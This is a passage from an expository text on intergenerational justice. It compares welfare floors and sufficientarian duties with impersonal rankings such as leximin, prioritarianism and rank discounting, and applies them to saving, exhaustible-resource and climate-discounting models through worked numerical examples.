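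Needs are also more predictable than preferences, and more closely tied to how people's lives go than income is. Meyer and Pölzler describe their arguments as neither fully comprehensive nor fully conclusive. Schuppert, in *Satisfying Future People's Basic Needs*, adds that we should leave future people several ways to meet each need, so that they can choose between them. A city whose only water source is one desalination plant would meet its residents' need for water but give them no choice of source. This requirement makes the duty more demanding, though it still doesn't require us to leave people far above the threshold.

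### From 100 to 11

Suppose the threshold is 10, and a policy replaces a future where everyone lives at 100 with one where everyone lives at 11. Under the threshold notion, the policy harms nobody, because everybody still has enough. This seems wrong even when the same people exist either way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a thief steals a new convertible from a rich owner, who remains far above any plausible threshold but has clearly been harmed.

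Meyer and Roser avoid this result by combining the two notions. On their view, an action can harm someone either by causing their life to be below the threshold or by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The theft is a harm of the second kind. Unruh also combines two kinds of harm in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, but compares how well off a person is with how well off they were at an earlier time.

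Neither combination helps if the people at 11 are different from those who would have lived at 100, because the people at 11 are above the threshold, have never been better off and would not otherwise have existed. This is the kind of choice that made the threshold notion seem necessary. So although the argument started from the badness of depletion, it gives an objection only to depletion that leaves people below the threshold.

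Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, discusses a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A pill makes sex more pleasurable but causes a mild defect, such as a missing thumb, in a child conceived afterwards. Taking it changes which child the parents conceive. A person without a thumb can have a good life, so a sufficiency standard does not rule out taking the pill. Rendall therefore adds a duty to give future people their fair share. The parent who takes the pill exploits a position of power over the child, as a doctor does by overcharging for a life-saving operation, even if the patient gains overall.

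This works well when the present generation gains from depletion, but less well when waste benefits nobody. If carelessness alone replaces a future at welfare level 100 with one at level 11, the present generation has taken nothing for itself.

Unruh suggests that a threshold can define benefits as well as harms. If the threshold is 10, people at 11 receive a benefit of 1 and people at 100 receive a benefit of 90, so a society that contains both may be unjust even though it harms nobody. But if everyone in one possible future is at 100 and everyone in another is at 11, benefits are equal within each future. To object to the second future, we have to compare its people with the different people who could have lived instead.

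### Worthwhile lives below the threshold

On the threshold notion, an act can also be harmful without seeming wrong. Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old girl who can have a child now, to whom she will give a poor start in life, or wait and have a different child with better prospects. Most people think she should wait. A second girl will soon become sterile, so she can only have a child now or never. If a child born now to either girl would have a life at 8, which is below the threshold, then on this notion both girls would harm their children by having them now. Yet Parfit sees no objection to the second girl having a child, provided it isn't worse for other people.

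One reply is that the second girl's child would be glad to be alive and would waive any right not to be born at 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intergenerational justice answers that people can have a legitimate complaint about how they came into existence without wishing they had never existed. That may be true of a child whose parents sold it into slavery before conceiving it, but it is much harder to believe of a child born to an enslaved couple who had no way to free themselves or the child.

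Another reply is to use a much lower threshold for decisions about creating people. If the threshold for creation is 2, the second girl does no harm. But choosing depletion also determines who will exist. If the lower threshold applies there too, leaving a generation at 4 does no harm either, and the argument no longer counts against B.

Rendall considers a principle that we should make new lives sufficient where we can, but may create worthwhile lives that can't reach sufficiency. This gives the expected answer about both girls. But the difference between them is another child whom only the first girl could have had, so the threshold alone no longer determines whether someone has acted wrongly.

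### When every policy falls short

Suppose every available policy leaves the third generation below 10, with the best leaving its members at 9 and another leaving them at 4. If any shortfall counted as harm, the present generation would do harm whatever it chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the threshold notion therefore adds that agents who can't avoid causing a shortfall do harm only if they fail to minimise it. Under this condition, choosing the policy that leaves people at 4 harms them, but choosing the one that leaves them at 9 doesn't.

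This is sensible guidance, but it changes the theory. The people at 9 and the people at 4 may be entirely different, so whether a policy harms the people who would exist under it now depends on how badly off other people would have been. The threshold notion was meant to avoid such comparisons. If minimising harm means minimising the total shortfall, the sadistic conclusion also returns, as it did for absolute priority with a threshold at 10.

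People can also always avoid threshold harm by having no more children. For this reason, Rendall rejects minimising the number of people with poor lives and considers the proportion instead. But if two of a parent's four children have enough, helping a third reach sufficiency raises the proportion with enough to three in four, while having five more healthy children raises it to seven in nine. Rendall therefore gives priority to bringing existing people up to the threshold.

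### The impersonal answer

Parfit's own solution is an impersonal view, which can count one future as worse than another even if it is worse for nobody. When two futures contain the same number of people, he proposes that the one with lower welfare is worse, even if different people would live in each. A future with everyone at 100 is then better than one with everyone at 11, and we don't need a floor to reach that verdict.

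Parfit supports this with two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. Doctors in the first programme test pregnant women for a condition and treat it, so that 1,000 children a year are born without a handicap they would otherwise have had. Doctors in the second test women before conception and advise those with a different condition to wait two months before conceiving. Again 1,000 children a year are born without the handicap, but they are different children from those who would have been born with it. Only cancelling the pregnancy tests would make particular children worse off, but Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile.

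On the combined view, the objection to cancelling the pregnancy tests may be stronger, because cancelling them can be a harm in both senses. Some people will welcome that result, since it gives extra weight to making an actual person worse off. Anyone who shares Parfit's judgement will see it as a reason to prefer the impersonal answer.

The table compares the views with a threshold of 10, assuming that nobody else is affected.

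| Case | Ordinary harm | Threshold harm | Combined view | Impersonal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people have 11 instead of 100 | Harm | No harm | Harm | Worse |
| Different people live, at 11 instead of 100 | No harm | No harm | No harm | Worse |
| Different people live, at 4 instead of 30 | No harm | Harm | Harm | Worse |
| A child lives at 8, and the alternative was no child | No harm | Harm | Harm | Depends on the value of adding a life |

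The last row shows a limit of Parfit's proposal, which covers only futures with equal numbers of people. Extending it requires a view about when an added life is an improvement. The proposal also doesn't settle whether A or B is better. Total utilitarianism favours B by 14, while a ranking that puts shortfalls first favours A. Both rankings are impersonal, so the non-identity problem gives no reason to prefer either.

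Meyer and Roser's argument supports a different kind of floor, a duty to future people not to leave them without enough. The duty doesn't rank (30, 30, 30) above (10, 10, 10), since neither outcome leaves anyone below the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intergenerational justice acknowledges that such duties may give us no reason to prefer a future of people living far above the threshold to a future with no people. Meyer and Roser allow for further duties to explain why such futures matter.

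A duty can also depend on what caused a shortfall. Unruh suggests that, when prevention is equally costly, it may matter whether people or natural processes are changing the climate. A ranking based only on welfare is the same in both cases. Someone can therefore accept the duty as a limit on what we may do to later generations and still rank the permitted policies by total welfare.

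## Priority to the worst off without a fixed floor

There are several impersonal alternatives to total utilitarianism and to a ranking that puts shortfalls first. They give extra weight to badly off generations without specifying how much welfare is enough. Most of them can rank policy A (30, 30, 30) above policy B (60, 40, 4), so it isn't obvious that we also need a floor at 10.

### Maximin and leximin

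Maximin compares only the lowest levels, so it ranks (30, 30, 30) and (60, 40, 30) as equally good. In 1970 Sen proposed leximin, which breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest levels, then the third-lowest, and so on, so it ranks (60, 40, 30) higher. Both rules rank A above B.

Leximin is harder to apply to infinite streams of generations, because full anonymity conflicts with strong Pareto. In *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams*, Asheim and Zuber (2011) keep full anonymity and ignore any generation that has infinitely many others below it. A stream with one generation at 50 and every later generation at 10 therefore ties with a stream in which every generation is at 10.

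Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, keep strong Pareto instead. When welfare comes in whole numbers from 0 upwards, their ranking compares two streams level by level, starting from the lowest. At each level, it compares which generations are at or below that level, taking the generations in order, and the first difference decides which stream ranks higher. A beats B at level 4 because of the third generation. But (5, 4) also beats (4, 5), so the order of generations matters. They prove that nobody can explicitly describe a ranking with the same concern for the worse off if welfare can take any value between 0 and 100.

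### The saving objection

Suppose the first generation has a welfare level of 12, and everyone after it will also be at 12 unless somebody saves. If the first generation gives up 1 unit, all later generations will have 100. Maximin compares the lowest levels, 11 with the sacrifice and 12 without it, and forbids the sacrifice. Leximin forbids it too, and both rules would forbid a sacrifice of even 0.01. The second generation then faces the same choice, so nobody ever saves.

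According to the HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, the best rate of saving under maximin is zero if there is no population growth or technical progress. Phelps and Riley found an exception in 1978 for generations that overlap, because later generations can partly repay people in old age for what they saved when young.

The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice made maximin famous, knew about this problem and didn't apply the rule to saving in this way. In later work, he proposed that each generation should save as it would have wanted earlier generations to save. Critics object that this ignores the first generation, which has no predecessors to benefit from. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* answers the objection, but in its account the people choosing the principle use maximax (picking the option with the best possible result) rather than maximin.

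A floor at 10 allows the sacrifice because everyone stays above 10 and saving increases total welfare. If the first generation starts at 8, saving 1 unit adds 1 to its shortfall but removes a shortfall of 2 from every later generation, so a rule that minimises the total shortfall also favours saving. Absolute priority forbids a sacrifice that takes the first generation from 12 to 9, but the objection is much stronger against maximin, which protects the poorest generation however well off it is.

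### Prioritarianism

Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, but they don't give anyone absolute priority. They rank outcomes by the sum g(u₁) + g(u₂) + …, where g is a concave function that rises more and more slowly. If g is the square root, as in the earlier examples, A ranks slightly ahead of B. In the saving case, the first generation's fall from 12 to 11 subtracts about 0.15, and each later generation's rise from 12 to 100 adds about 6.5, so saving is clearly better.

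The result depends on how sharply g curves. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, describe a family of curves that Anthony Atkinson used in 1970 to measure income inequality:

g(u) = u^(1−ε) / (1 − ε)

When ε is 0, this gives the plain sum, and ε = 0.5 gives the same ranking as square roots. For ε = 1 we use the logarithm. As ε grows, the ranking approaches maximin. To compare different curves, we can find the welfare level that would be exactly as good as B if all three generations had it. For A, this level is always 30.

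| ε | Equal level as good as B | A or B? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.7 | B |
| 0.25 | 31.9 | B |
| 0.5 | 28.7 | A |
| 1 | 21.3 | A |
| 2 | 10.3 | A |

The ranking switches at about 0.4. Prioritarians therefore need a reason to choose 0.5 over 0.3, much as defenders of floors need a reason to choose 10 over 3.

They also require a zero point. If we add 100 to everyone's welfare under both policies, the square-root totals become 34.2 for A and 34.7 for B, so B ranks higher. But multiplying all the numbers by 2 never changes a ranking based on one of these curves. They therefore require only one benchmark, a neutral life, while a floor at 10 requires two.

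### Discounting by rank

Rawls complained that utilitarianism could demand "heavy sacrifices of the poorer generations" for the sake of richer ones. James Mirrlees had calculated that, without discounting, present generations should save up to half of their net income. Discounting reduces this burden, but Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, point out that it protects the poor only if later generations are richer. They propose discounting by a generation's rank in welfare instead of its position in time:

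W = (1 − β) × [g(u₍₁₎) + βg(u₍₂₎) + β²g(u₍₃₎) + …]

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest welfare level in the stream, u₍₂₎ is the next lowest, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If welfare never falls over time, this is the same as ordinary discounted utilitarianism. Rearranging the generations doesn't change the score, though it can under ordinary discounting.

Suppose everyone after the third generation has 100, g(u) is simply u, and β is 0.75. Leaving out the factor 1 − β and the later generations, which are the same under both policies, the scores are:

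- A: 30 + 0.75 × 30 + 0.5625 × 30 ≈ 69.4
- B: 4 + 0.75 × 40 + 0.5625 × 60 ≈ 67.8

A ranks higher. If β is 0.9, B wins by 88.6 to 81.3. The switch comes at about 0.78.

If everyone after the third generation has 30 instead, infinitely many generations are worse off than the ones at 40 and 60, so those two never get a place in the order. Zuber and Asheim's extended rule gives them no weight, so B scores the same as (4, 30, 30, …) and A ranks higher for every β.

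Ignoring such generations can be costly. Compare these two streams:

- 20, 40, 15, 45, 12, 48, …
- 15, 20, 12, 40, 10, 45, …

Every generation is better off in the first stream. But if both continue in the same way, they contain the same numbers in a different order, so any rule that treats all reorderings as equally good must rank the two streams equally.

When later generations are worse off, discounting by rank gives them more weight than the present one. With a rate of 1 percent per place and g(u) = u, a generation 50 places below the present one counts about 1.65 times as much. Zuber and Asheim explain that in climate policy, a stronger aversion to inequality favours gradual emissions cuts if future people will be richer despite climate change, and strong action if they will be poorer.

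A society that uses this rule may abandon its plans. Suppose one plan gives three generations welfare levels of 20, 16 and 40, another gives them 20, 10 and 50, and every later generation has 100 under both. With β at 0.75, the first plan scores 53.5 and the second 53.1, so society chooses the first. After the first generation has died, the scores for the next two are 46 and 47.5, so society switches to the second plan. The ranking reverses because the first generation came between the other two in rank, and removing it raises the weight of the third. Society could avoid the reversal by continuing to count the dead, but then how well the Romans lived could affect our decisions. Zuber and Asheim acknowledge the inconsistency, though it causes no problem in the two growth models they study.

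### Counting the present only when it is worse off

*Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden 2009) begins with a principle called Hammond Equity for the Future. If a sacrifice by the present generation raises the welfare of every later generation by the same amount, and the present generation is still better off than they are, the result can't be worse. For example, 40 now and 10 for ever after is at least as good as 60 now and 4 for ever after. Applying the principle requires only knowing who is better off. Utilitarians can accept it, because a single loss of 20 is small next to an endless series of gains of 6.

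Together with some standard axioms, the principle leads to rules that count the present generation's welfare only if the future is better off. If u is the present generation's welfare and F is the score of everything after it, one such rule is:

- W = (1 − β)u + βF, if u is less than F
- W = F, if u is at least F

We score a stream that eventually becomes constant by starting with the constant part and working backwards. With β at 0.9, 12 for ever scores 12 and 11 followed by 100 for ever scores 91.1, so saving is ranked higher here, whereas under maximin it is ranked lower. In the forest example described earlier, the steady plan scores 0.25, while felling the forest scores 0 because it leaves every later generation at 0.

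The ranking of A and B depends on how well off later generations are. If everyone later has 30, A scores 30 and B scores 27.4. If everyone later has 100, B ranks higher, at 82.8 to 81.0, even though the third generation still has only 4.

The drawback is that this rule ignores some gains. It treats 60 now and 30 for ever after as no better than 30 for ever. Asheim and colleagues show that this follows from the equity principle and a mild form of continuity. The principle implies that 30.2 now and 30.1 for ever after is at least as good as 60 now and 30 for ever after. The same holds for 30.002 now and 30.001 for ever after, and for values as close to 30 as we like. Continuity then implies that 30 for ever is also at least as good.

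### Absolute level or relative position

These rules all respond to welfare levels, but some respond only to how one generation compares with others. One useful test is to add the same amount to everyone's welfare in both outcomes, which changes absolute levels but not relative positions. Another is to test for separability by changing the welfare level of an unaffected generation. The table shows whether each change can affect each rule's ranking, assuming finite populations and g(u) = u in the rank-discounted rule.

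| Rule | Same amount added to everyone | Different level for an unaffected generation |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | No | No |
| Leximin | No | No |
| Maximin | No | Yes |
| Rank-discounted sum | No | Yes |
| Sum of square roots | Yes | No |
| Shortfalls below 10, then total welfare | Yes | No |

Leximin passes both tests, as total welfare does, but it isn't level-blind, because adding different amounts to different people can change its ranking. The sustainable recursive rule, which applies only to endless streams, gives the same answers as maximin.

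Only the last two rules in the table depend on absolute welfare levels in the way that matters for a floor. If we add a million to everyone's welfare under A and B, maximin protects the third generation as strongly as before, although nobody is near destitution. Prioritarianism is therefore the closest alternative to a floor.

Relative position can still matter morally. Asheim and colleagues suggest that (1, 4, 5, 5, …) may be better than (2, 2, 5, 5, …) even if (1, 4, 2, 2, …) isn't better than (2, 2, 2, 2, …). In both pairs, moving from the second stream to the first lowers the first generation's welfare by 1 and raises the second generation's by 2. After this gain, the second generation remains poorer than later generations in the first pair but becomes the richest in the second. The last two rules in the table ignore unaffected generations, so they must treat the pairs alike. With β at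 0.9, the sustainable recursive rule gives the suggested answer for both pairs.

### Weights that depend on overall welfare

Under Atkinson's curves, doubling everyone's welfare never changes a ranking. Echenique and colleagues question this with an example about income. We might prefer that two people have $50,000 each rather than $95,000 and $25,000, so that neither is close to poverty. But we might also prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. The second pair of options is the first with every income doubled, so none of Atkinson's curves allows both preferences.

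A floor at $40,000 does allow both. So does a fixed curve with a different shape, such as g(u) = u − 1000e^(−u/10), with u in thousands of dollars. Echenique and colleagues use a third method, in which the priority of the worst off depends on how well off society is overall. In a simple version, society's welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − ρ(v)) × average + ρ(v) × lowest

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0, only the average matters, and if it is 1, only the lowest level does.

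Society's welfare appears on both sides of the equation to rule out mismatches between the priority given to the worst off and the outcome it leads to. For example, suppose two patients have survival chances of 10 and 50 percent, and a ventilator would double the chance of whoever gets it. A hospital maximises the average chance when overall welfare is below 0.4, and the lowest chance otherwise. If it maximises the average, it treats the stronger patient and welfare is 0.55, which is above 0.4, so it should have maximised the lowest chance. If it maximises the lowest chance, it treats the weaker patient and welfare is 0.2, so it should have maximised the average.

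To give the worst off more priority in a poorer society, we can set ρ(v) to 1 − v/50 up to a welfare of 50 and to 0 above that. A then scores 30 and B scores 10.3. If everyone's welfare doubles, A scores 60 and B scores 69.3, so the ranking reverses without any individual having to reach a threshold.

If ρ instead drops suddenly from 1 to 0 when v passes 10, the rule becomes very similar to a floor. It uses maximin until everyone is above 10, and the average after that. B scores 4, A scores 30, and the earlier policy D, which gives (60, 25, 11), scores 32. A rule that minimises shortfalls and then maximises total welfare gives the same order. The two rules differ when nobody has enough. The sudden-drop rule ranks (4, 4, 4) above (9, 9, 3), although their total shortfalls are 18 and 9.

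Echenique and colleagues were mainly interested in triage, where priority changes in the opposite direction, with the worst off getting less of it as conditions worsen. Doctors usually treat the sickest patients first, but crisis guidelines tell them to save as many lives as possible. When floodwater cut off a New Orleans hospital after Hurricane Katrina, staff began by evacuating the patients who could walk and evacuated the critically ill last. If worse conditions always justified less concern for the worst off, floors would give them priority just when they should get less.

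Triage doesn't establish priority to the worst off, because the sickest patients often gain least from treatment. In the ventilator example, treatment raises the stronger patient's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and the weaker patient's by 10. The two patients' combined shortfall from certain survival is 90 points if the stronger one is treated and 130 if the weaker one is, so minimising shortfalls also means treating the stronger patient. Some policies do favour the worst off. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia gave scholarships to the poorest students to keep them in school.

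### Small gains for many people

Defenders of floors have a strong reply to prioritarians, which is that enough small gains to the rich outweigh one person's destitution, however much priority the worst off get. Suppose one person's welfare falls from 10 to 1. If we sum the square roots of people's welfare, only 44 people need to rise from 100 to 101 to make up for this. If we instead sum −1/u², where u is a person's welfare, we give much more priority to the worst off, but the number needed is still only about 502,000, a tiny share of everyone who may ever live.

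Discounting by rank can prevent many small gains from outweighing one person's fall, without using a threshold. If β is 0.9 and g is the square root, the person's fall subtracts about 2.16 from the sum (leaving out the factor 1 − β). Any number of people rising from 100 to 101 can add at most 0.45, because the weights shrink quickly with rank.

But the same limit applies to large gains. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, considers a population of a million with square roots and a β of about 0.99. The rule then prefers an outcome where everyone has 100 to one where one person has 90, 999 people have 100 and the other 999,000 have 300. It requires almost everyone to give up 200 units so that one person who is already well off can gain 10, which a floor at 10 would not require.

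Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed in 2010 that the conflict is more general. Their first principle, as in the earlier impossibility proof, is that a large gain for a very poor person must outweigh small losses to any number of rich people. Their second is only that large gains for everyone else must sometimes outweigh one person's small loss. No ranking satisfies both principles together with three standard conditions: an outcome is better if everyone gains, a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse, and the ranking of two outcomes stays the same if we replace each with several copies of itself.

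Sakamoto shows what happens if we protect the worse off in this way at every level, without a threshold. Suppose that, for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some loss small enough that any number of better-off people should bear it. Together with anonymity, strong Pareto and the condition about copies, this leads to leximin. An example shows why:

1. Compare (10, 100, 100) with (10.9, 20, 20), and make 1,000 copies of each.
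2. In the copies of the first outcome, raise the people at 10 to 10.9 one at a time, and take 0.08 from everyone at 100 each time. Suppose 0.08 is small enough for the principle to apply, so no step makes things worse. (If it isn't, we can use a smaller loss and more copies.)
3. After 1,000 steps, the people who had 100 have 20, so we have reached the copies of the second outcome.
4. By the condition about copies, (10.9, 20, 20) is at least as good as (10, 100, 100).

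So a principle about small losses requires enormous ones, and the saving objection applies again. A threshold keeps this argument from applying to people who are well off, but the earlier objection to absolute priority still applies below the threshold.

Prioritarians can therefore answer that avoiding enormous sacrifices for tiny gains requires letting many small gains outweigh one person's destitution. They can choose a curve steep enough that outweighing the destitution takes a billion such gains instead of 44, and still allow the first generation to save. Anyone sure that no number of small gains could be enough still has a reason to want a floor, despite the problem of tiny shortfalls.

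## Floors in saving, resource and climate policy

In the saving example, the first generation could raise all its successors from 12 to 100 by giving up 1 unit. But societies also burn oil and gas that they cannot replace, so later generations may be poorer than earlier ones. Economists study such choices with models in which a planner decides how much each generation consumes. A floor can completely change which plan is best, and if the floor is too high, no plan can meet it.

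### Capital and an exhaustible resource

The standard model of a resource that runs out comes from work that Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal and Robert Solow published in 1974. Long and Martinet (2016), in *How to Take Rights Seriously*, use a version that works like this:

1. Society starts with capital K, such as machines and buildings, and a stock S of a resource such as oil, which never grows back.
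2. At each moment, it extracts the resource at a rate r and produces K^α × r^β. The constants α and β measure how much each input matters, and α is the larger.
3. It consumes part of this output and adds the rest to its capital.

Without the resource there is no output, but a society with more capital can produce the same output from less of the resource. Consumption can therefore stay level for ever if capital builds up fast enough as extraction dwindles. The highest level that can last is

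c = (1 − β) × [(α − β)S]^(β/(1−β)) × K^((α−β)/(1−β))

Suppose α is 0.75, β is 0.25, K is 16 and S is 32, and we measure time in generations of 25 years. The highest steady consumption is then 12, which society maintains by always producing 16 and investing 4. (In this section, the numbers measure consumption unless the text mentions welfare.)

| Generations from now | Capital | Resource left | Extraction rate | Return on capital, per year |
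|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 3% |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 48 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1% |
| 12 | 64 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75% |

A planner who maximises discounted welfare rejects this path, even though it is feasible. Suppose the discount rate is 1 percent a year. Twelve generations from now, investing 1 unit yields 1.0075 units a year later, which are worth only about 0.998 after discounting, so the planner does better by letting people consume the unit straight away.

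In general, consumption on the planner's best path grows at a rate of σ × (return on capital − discount rate), where σ is positive and measures how readily the planner shifts consumption between dates. The return on capital falls towards zero as the resource runs down, so consumption must eventually decline at any positive discount rate. Dasgupta and Heal found that consumption approaches zero.

Renewable resources can have the same problem. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) shows that the best discounted path can sustain both consumption and the resource only if the resource grows faster than the discount rate. A forest that grows by 2 percent a year fails this test at a discount rate of 3 percent. Consumption may still be sustainable if knowledge grows fast enough to make up for the lost trees.

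The steady 12 depends on the generous assumption that capital never wears out. If it wore out at a constant rate, no positive level of consumption could last forever, because replacing worn-out capital would take more of the resource than society has. But the model also leaves out technological progress, which could make a higher floor feasible.

### Adding a fixed floor

Suppose we require every generation to consume at least 10, which is feasible because everyone could have 12. This floor protects distant generations from ruin, but the discounting planner gives early generations more than 10 and later ones only the required 10, for ever.

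No path satisfies a floor of 13. Any positive floor affects the plan here, because consumption would approach zero without it. In models without an exhaustible resource, a floor is often so low that it never affects the plan.

Whether a floor is feasible also depends on how much capital society starts with. Roulleau-Pasdeloup (2026), in *An Arbitrarily Precise Global Closed Form Approximation for the Neoclassical Growth Model*, proves that an economy with a subsistence level needs a minimum amount of starting capital. Suppose a capital stock of k produces √k, and society has to replace a tenth of its capital each period. If the floor is 0.9, the minimum starting capital is 1, which produces 1 and leaves 0.9 after replacement. An economy that starts with 0.81 produces only 0.9. People must consume all of it to meet the floor, so nothing is left for replacement, capital shrinks, and output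 drops below the floor. In this example, no floor above 2.5 can last, however much capital society starts with.

An economy that starts just above the minimum can respect the floor, but in Roulleau-Pasdeloup's solution everyone stays exactly at the floor until enough capital has built up. *Why wait?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result, that people close to subsistence barely save. A common formula with this effect measures welfare as the logarithm of consumption above the floor. With a floor of 10, σ = 1 and a return 2 percentage points above the discount rate, consumption grows by about 1.7 percent a year for a society consuming 60 and by 0.02 percent for one consuming 10.1.

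The two results differ because a little extra consumption at the floor has a different value in each model. Under the logarithmic formula its value has no limit, so the planner never leaves anyone exactly at the floor. In Roulleau-Pasdeloup's model the value is finite, and a high enough return on investment outweighs it. So a poor society can't tell how much to save just from knowing that a subsistence level exists.

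Two floors can also conflict. If the society that can sustain consumption of 12 has to leave half its resource in the ground, the most it can sustain drops to about 9.5. It can guarantee everyone 10 or preserve half the resource, but not both. A limit on total carbon emissions also lowers sustainable consumption, because it requires leaving some fossil fuel unburned.

### Who bears a shortfall

Suppose society keeps half the resource in the ground anyway. It could hold every generation at 9.5, or it could give each generation 10 until the usable resource and the capital run out. That would take at least twelve generations, and everyone later would have nothing.

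A hard constraint at 10 forbids both plans. Comparing running totals of shortfalls favours the first plan, because its total grows by 0.5 per generation, while the second's eventually grows by 10 per generation. But counting the people who reach 10 favours the second, since nobody does under the first. Timmer lists 2017 work by Simo Kyllönen and Alessandra Basso among the views that aim to bring as many people as possible above the threshold. Someone with only that aim would have to choose the second plan, even though it ends in collapse.

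In *Emissions Sufficientarianism*, Duus-Otterstrom (2024) argues that only subsistence emissions are permissible. On this view, the present generation should give up its luxuries so that later people don't have to choose between sacrificing themselves and contributing to very dangerous climate change. Nobody knows how much carbon people will have to emit to meet their subsistence needs. Suppose the atmosphere can safely absorb another 100 units, and subsistence will require somewhere between 50 and 100. If we use 30 on long-haul holidays and large houses, later people may need 100 and have only 70.

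This is a reasonable way to assign the risk, because people who give up a holiday lose much less than people who go without heating. But the conclusion is very strict. If clean energy soon becomes cheap everywhere, subsistence will require few emissions, and giving up luxury emissions will have achieved little. The present generation could also protect later ones by developing clean energy, and some of that work might produce emissions that nobody needs for subsistence. A ban on luxury emissions is therefore only one way to protect a welfare floor, and other ways might perhaps require less sacrifice.

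### Letting the planner choose the minimum

Long and Martinet avoid impossible floors by making the minimum part of the plan. The planner chooses a guaranteed minimum and a path that respects it, to maximise

score = w × R + (1 − w) × W

Here W is total discounted welfare, and R is an index of the minimums that every generation has a right to, such as a level of consumption or a stock of oil left in the ground. The weight w is between 0 and 1.

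Their axioms include strong Pareto for welfare and a requirement that we can measure the value of rights in units of welfare, as if an imaginary extra person enjoyed them. Rights therefore never have absolute priority, and a large enough gain in welfare can always justify a lower guarantee. Many philosophers who defend rights would reject this.

Suppose the only right is to a minimum level of consumption. Its weight affects the plan as follows:

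- If w is 0, there is no guarantee, and consumption approaches zero.
- If w is positive but small, the guarantee is positive. Consumption reaches the guaranteed level after a finite time and then stays there for ever.
- If w is large enough, the guarantee is the highest feasible level. Consumption is constant from the start, so the right determines the whole path.

Even a tiny weight guarantees a minimum above zero, because raising it slightly from zero affects only the very distant future, and discounting makes the resulting loss negligible.

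The weight at which the right takes over depends on how we measure welfare. In the example with a steady 12, let R be the guaranteed consumption and let welfare be the logarithm of consumption, discounted at 1 percent a year. If we add up welfare by generation and solve the model's optimality conditions, the switch comes at a weight of about 0.22. If we add it up by year, W is 25 times as large and the switch comes at about 0.87. Long and Martinet also consider multiplying W by the discount rate, so that the value of a constant stream equals its level, which puts the switch at about 0.06. We therefore can't judge how seriously a society takes rights from a weight of 0.5 unless we know the units of welfare.

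If society also values leaving some of the resource in the ground, giving rights more weight can lower guaranteed consumption. This happens when neither guarantee can be raised without lowering the other. Consumption counts towards both rights and welfare, while the preserved resource counts only as a right, so putting more weight on rights favours the resource.

#### The discount rate for public projects

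When everyone consumes 12, consumption doesn't grow, so people who discount welfare at 1 percent a year will choose this path only if their savings earn 1 percent. But capital earns 3 percent at first and 0.75 percent after twelve generations. To keep consumption constant, the government has to tax saving in the early generations and subsidise it in later ones.

The planner judges public projects by the return on capital, because the value of the guarantee accounts for the difference between that return and the ordinary discount rate. Twelve generations from now, a dam that returns 0.9 percent a year would fail a test at the ordinary rate of 1 percent but is worth building, because other investments return only 0.75 percent. For the first generation, a dam that returns 2 percent would pass the ordinary test but isn't worth building, because other capital earns 3 percent. So a guarantee for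 future people doesn't always call for a lower discount rate.

#### The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion

Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado and Ngo Van Long proposed a similar rule in 2009, in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*. It combines Jeremy Bentham's concern for total welfare with Rawls's concern for the worst off:

score = (1 − w) × (discounted total welfare) + w × (lowest welfare level reached)

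Without discounting, policy B's total is 14 higher than policy A's, but its lowest level is 26 lower, so A ranks higher if w is above 0.35. In the forest example, discounting alone favours felling, but the steady plan ranks higher if w is above about 0.17. Unlike maximin, this rule lets a poor first generation save for much richer successors, because it also counts the successors' gains.

If the only right in Long and Martinet's formula is a right to a minimum level of welfare, and R equals that level, the two criteria choose the same plan. The advantage of their formula is that it can include several rights, such as a right to a preserved resource.

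In a standard model of capital accumulation, the best path under the mixed criterion settles at a level that depends on society's starting capital, and the minimum is binding along part of that path. Under ordinary discounting, poor and rich societies usually end up at the same level. The mixed criterion can leave a society that starts poor permanently poorer, because protecting its early generations limits how much they save.

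Neither criterion contains a floor in the strict sense. If society starts with half as much capital and half as much of the resource, the highest steady consumption is 6, so the minimum guaranteed under either criterion is at most 6, even if people need 10. With a fixed floor of 10, everyone would at least be counted as falling short.

Guarantees that a planner chooses can also change. Long and Martinet acknowledge that a later planner who repeats the calculation will probably choose a different minimum, because the available resources and what must be given up to meet the guarantee will have changed. They point out that later generations may benefit from new opportunities. But a right that each generation can reset protects distant people less than a fixed standard would.

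### Discounting when there is a threshold

Most climate economics uses discount rates instead of explicit guarantees. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, start from a standard formula for discounting future consumption:

discount rate = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate at which we discount welfare itself, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. If ρ is 0, η is 2 and consumption per person grows by 1.5 percent a year, the discount rate on consumption is 3 percent. If climate change instead makes consumption per person fall by 1 percent a year, the discount rate is −2 percent, so an extra unit of consumption is worth more to future people than to us.

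In *Intergenerational Sufficientarianism, Climate Change and Discounting*, Kyllönen explains that defenders of a threshold for every generation usually set ρ at 0, because people's basic needs matter equally whenever they live. They may still discount because the future is uncertain, or because of how much each generation should save. Some of these views require high saving until the atmosphere is relatively stable and more moderate saving afterwards. Kyllönen therefore studies how different thresholds affect the choice of η.

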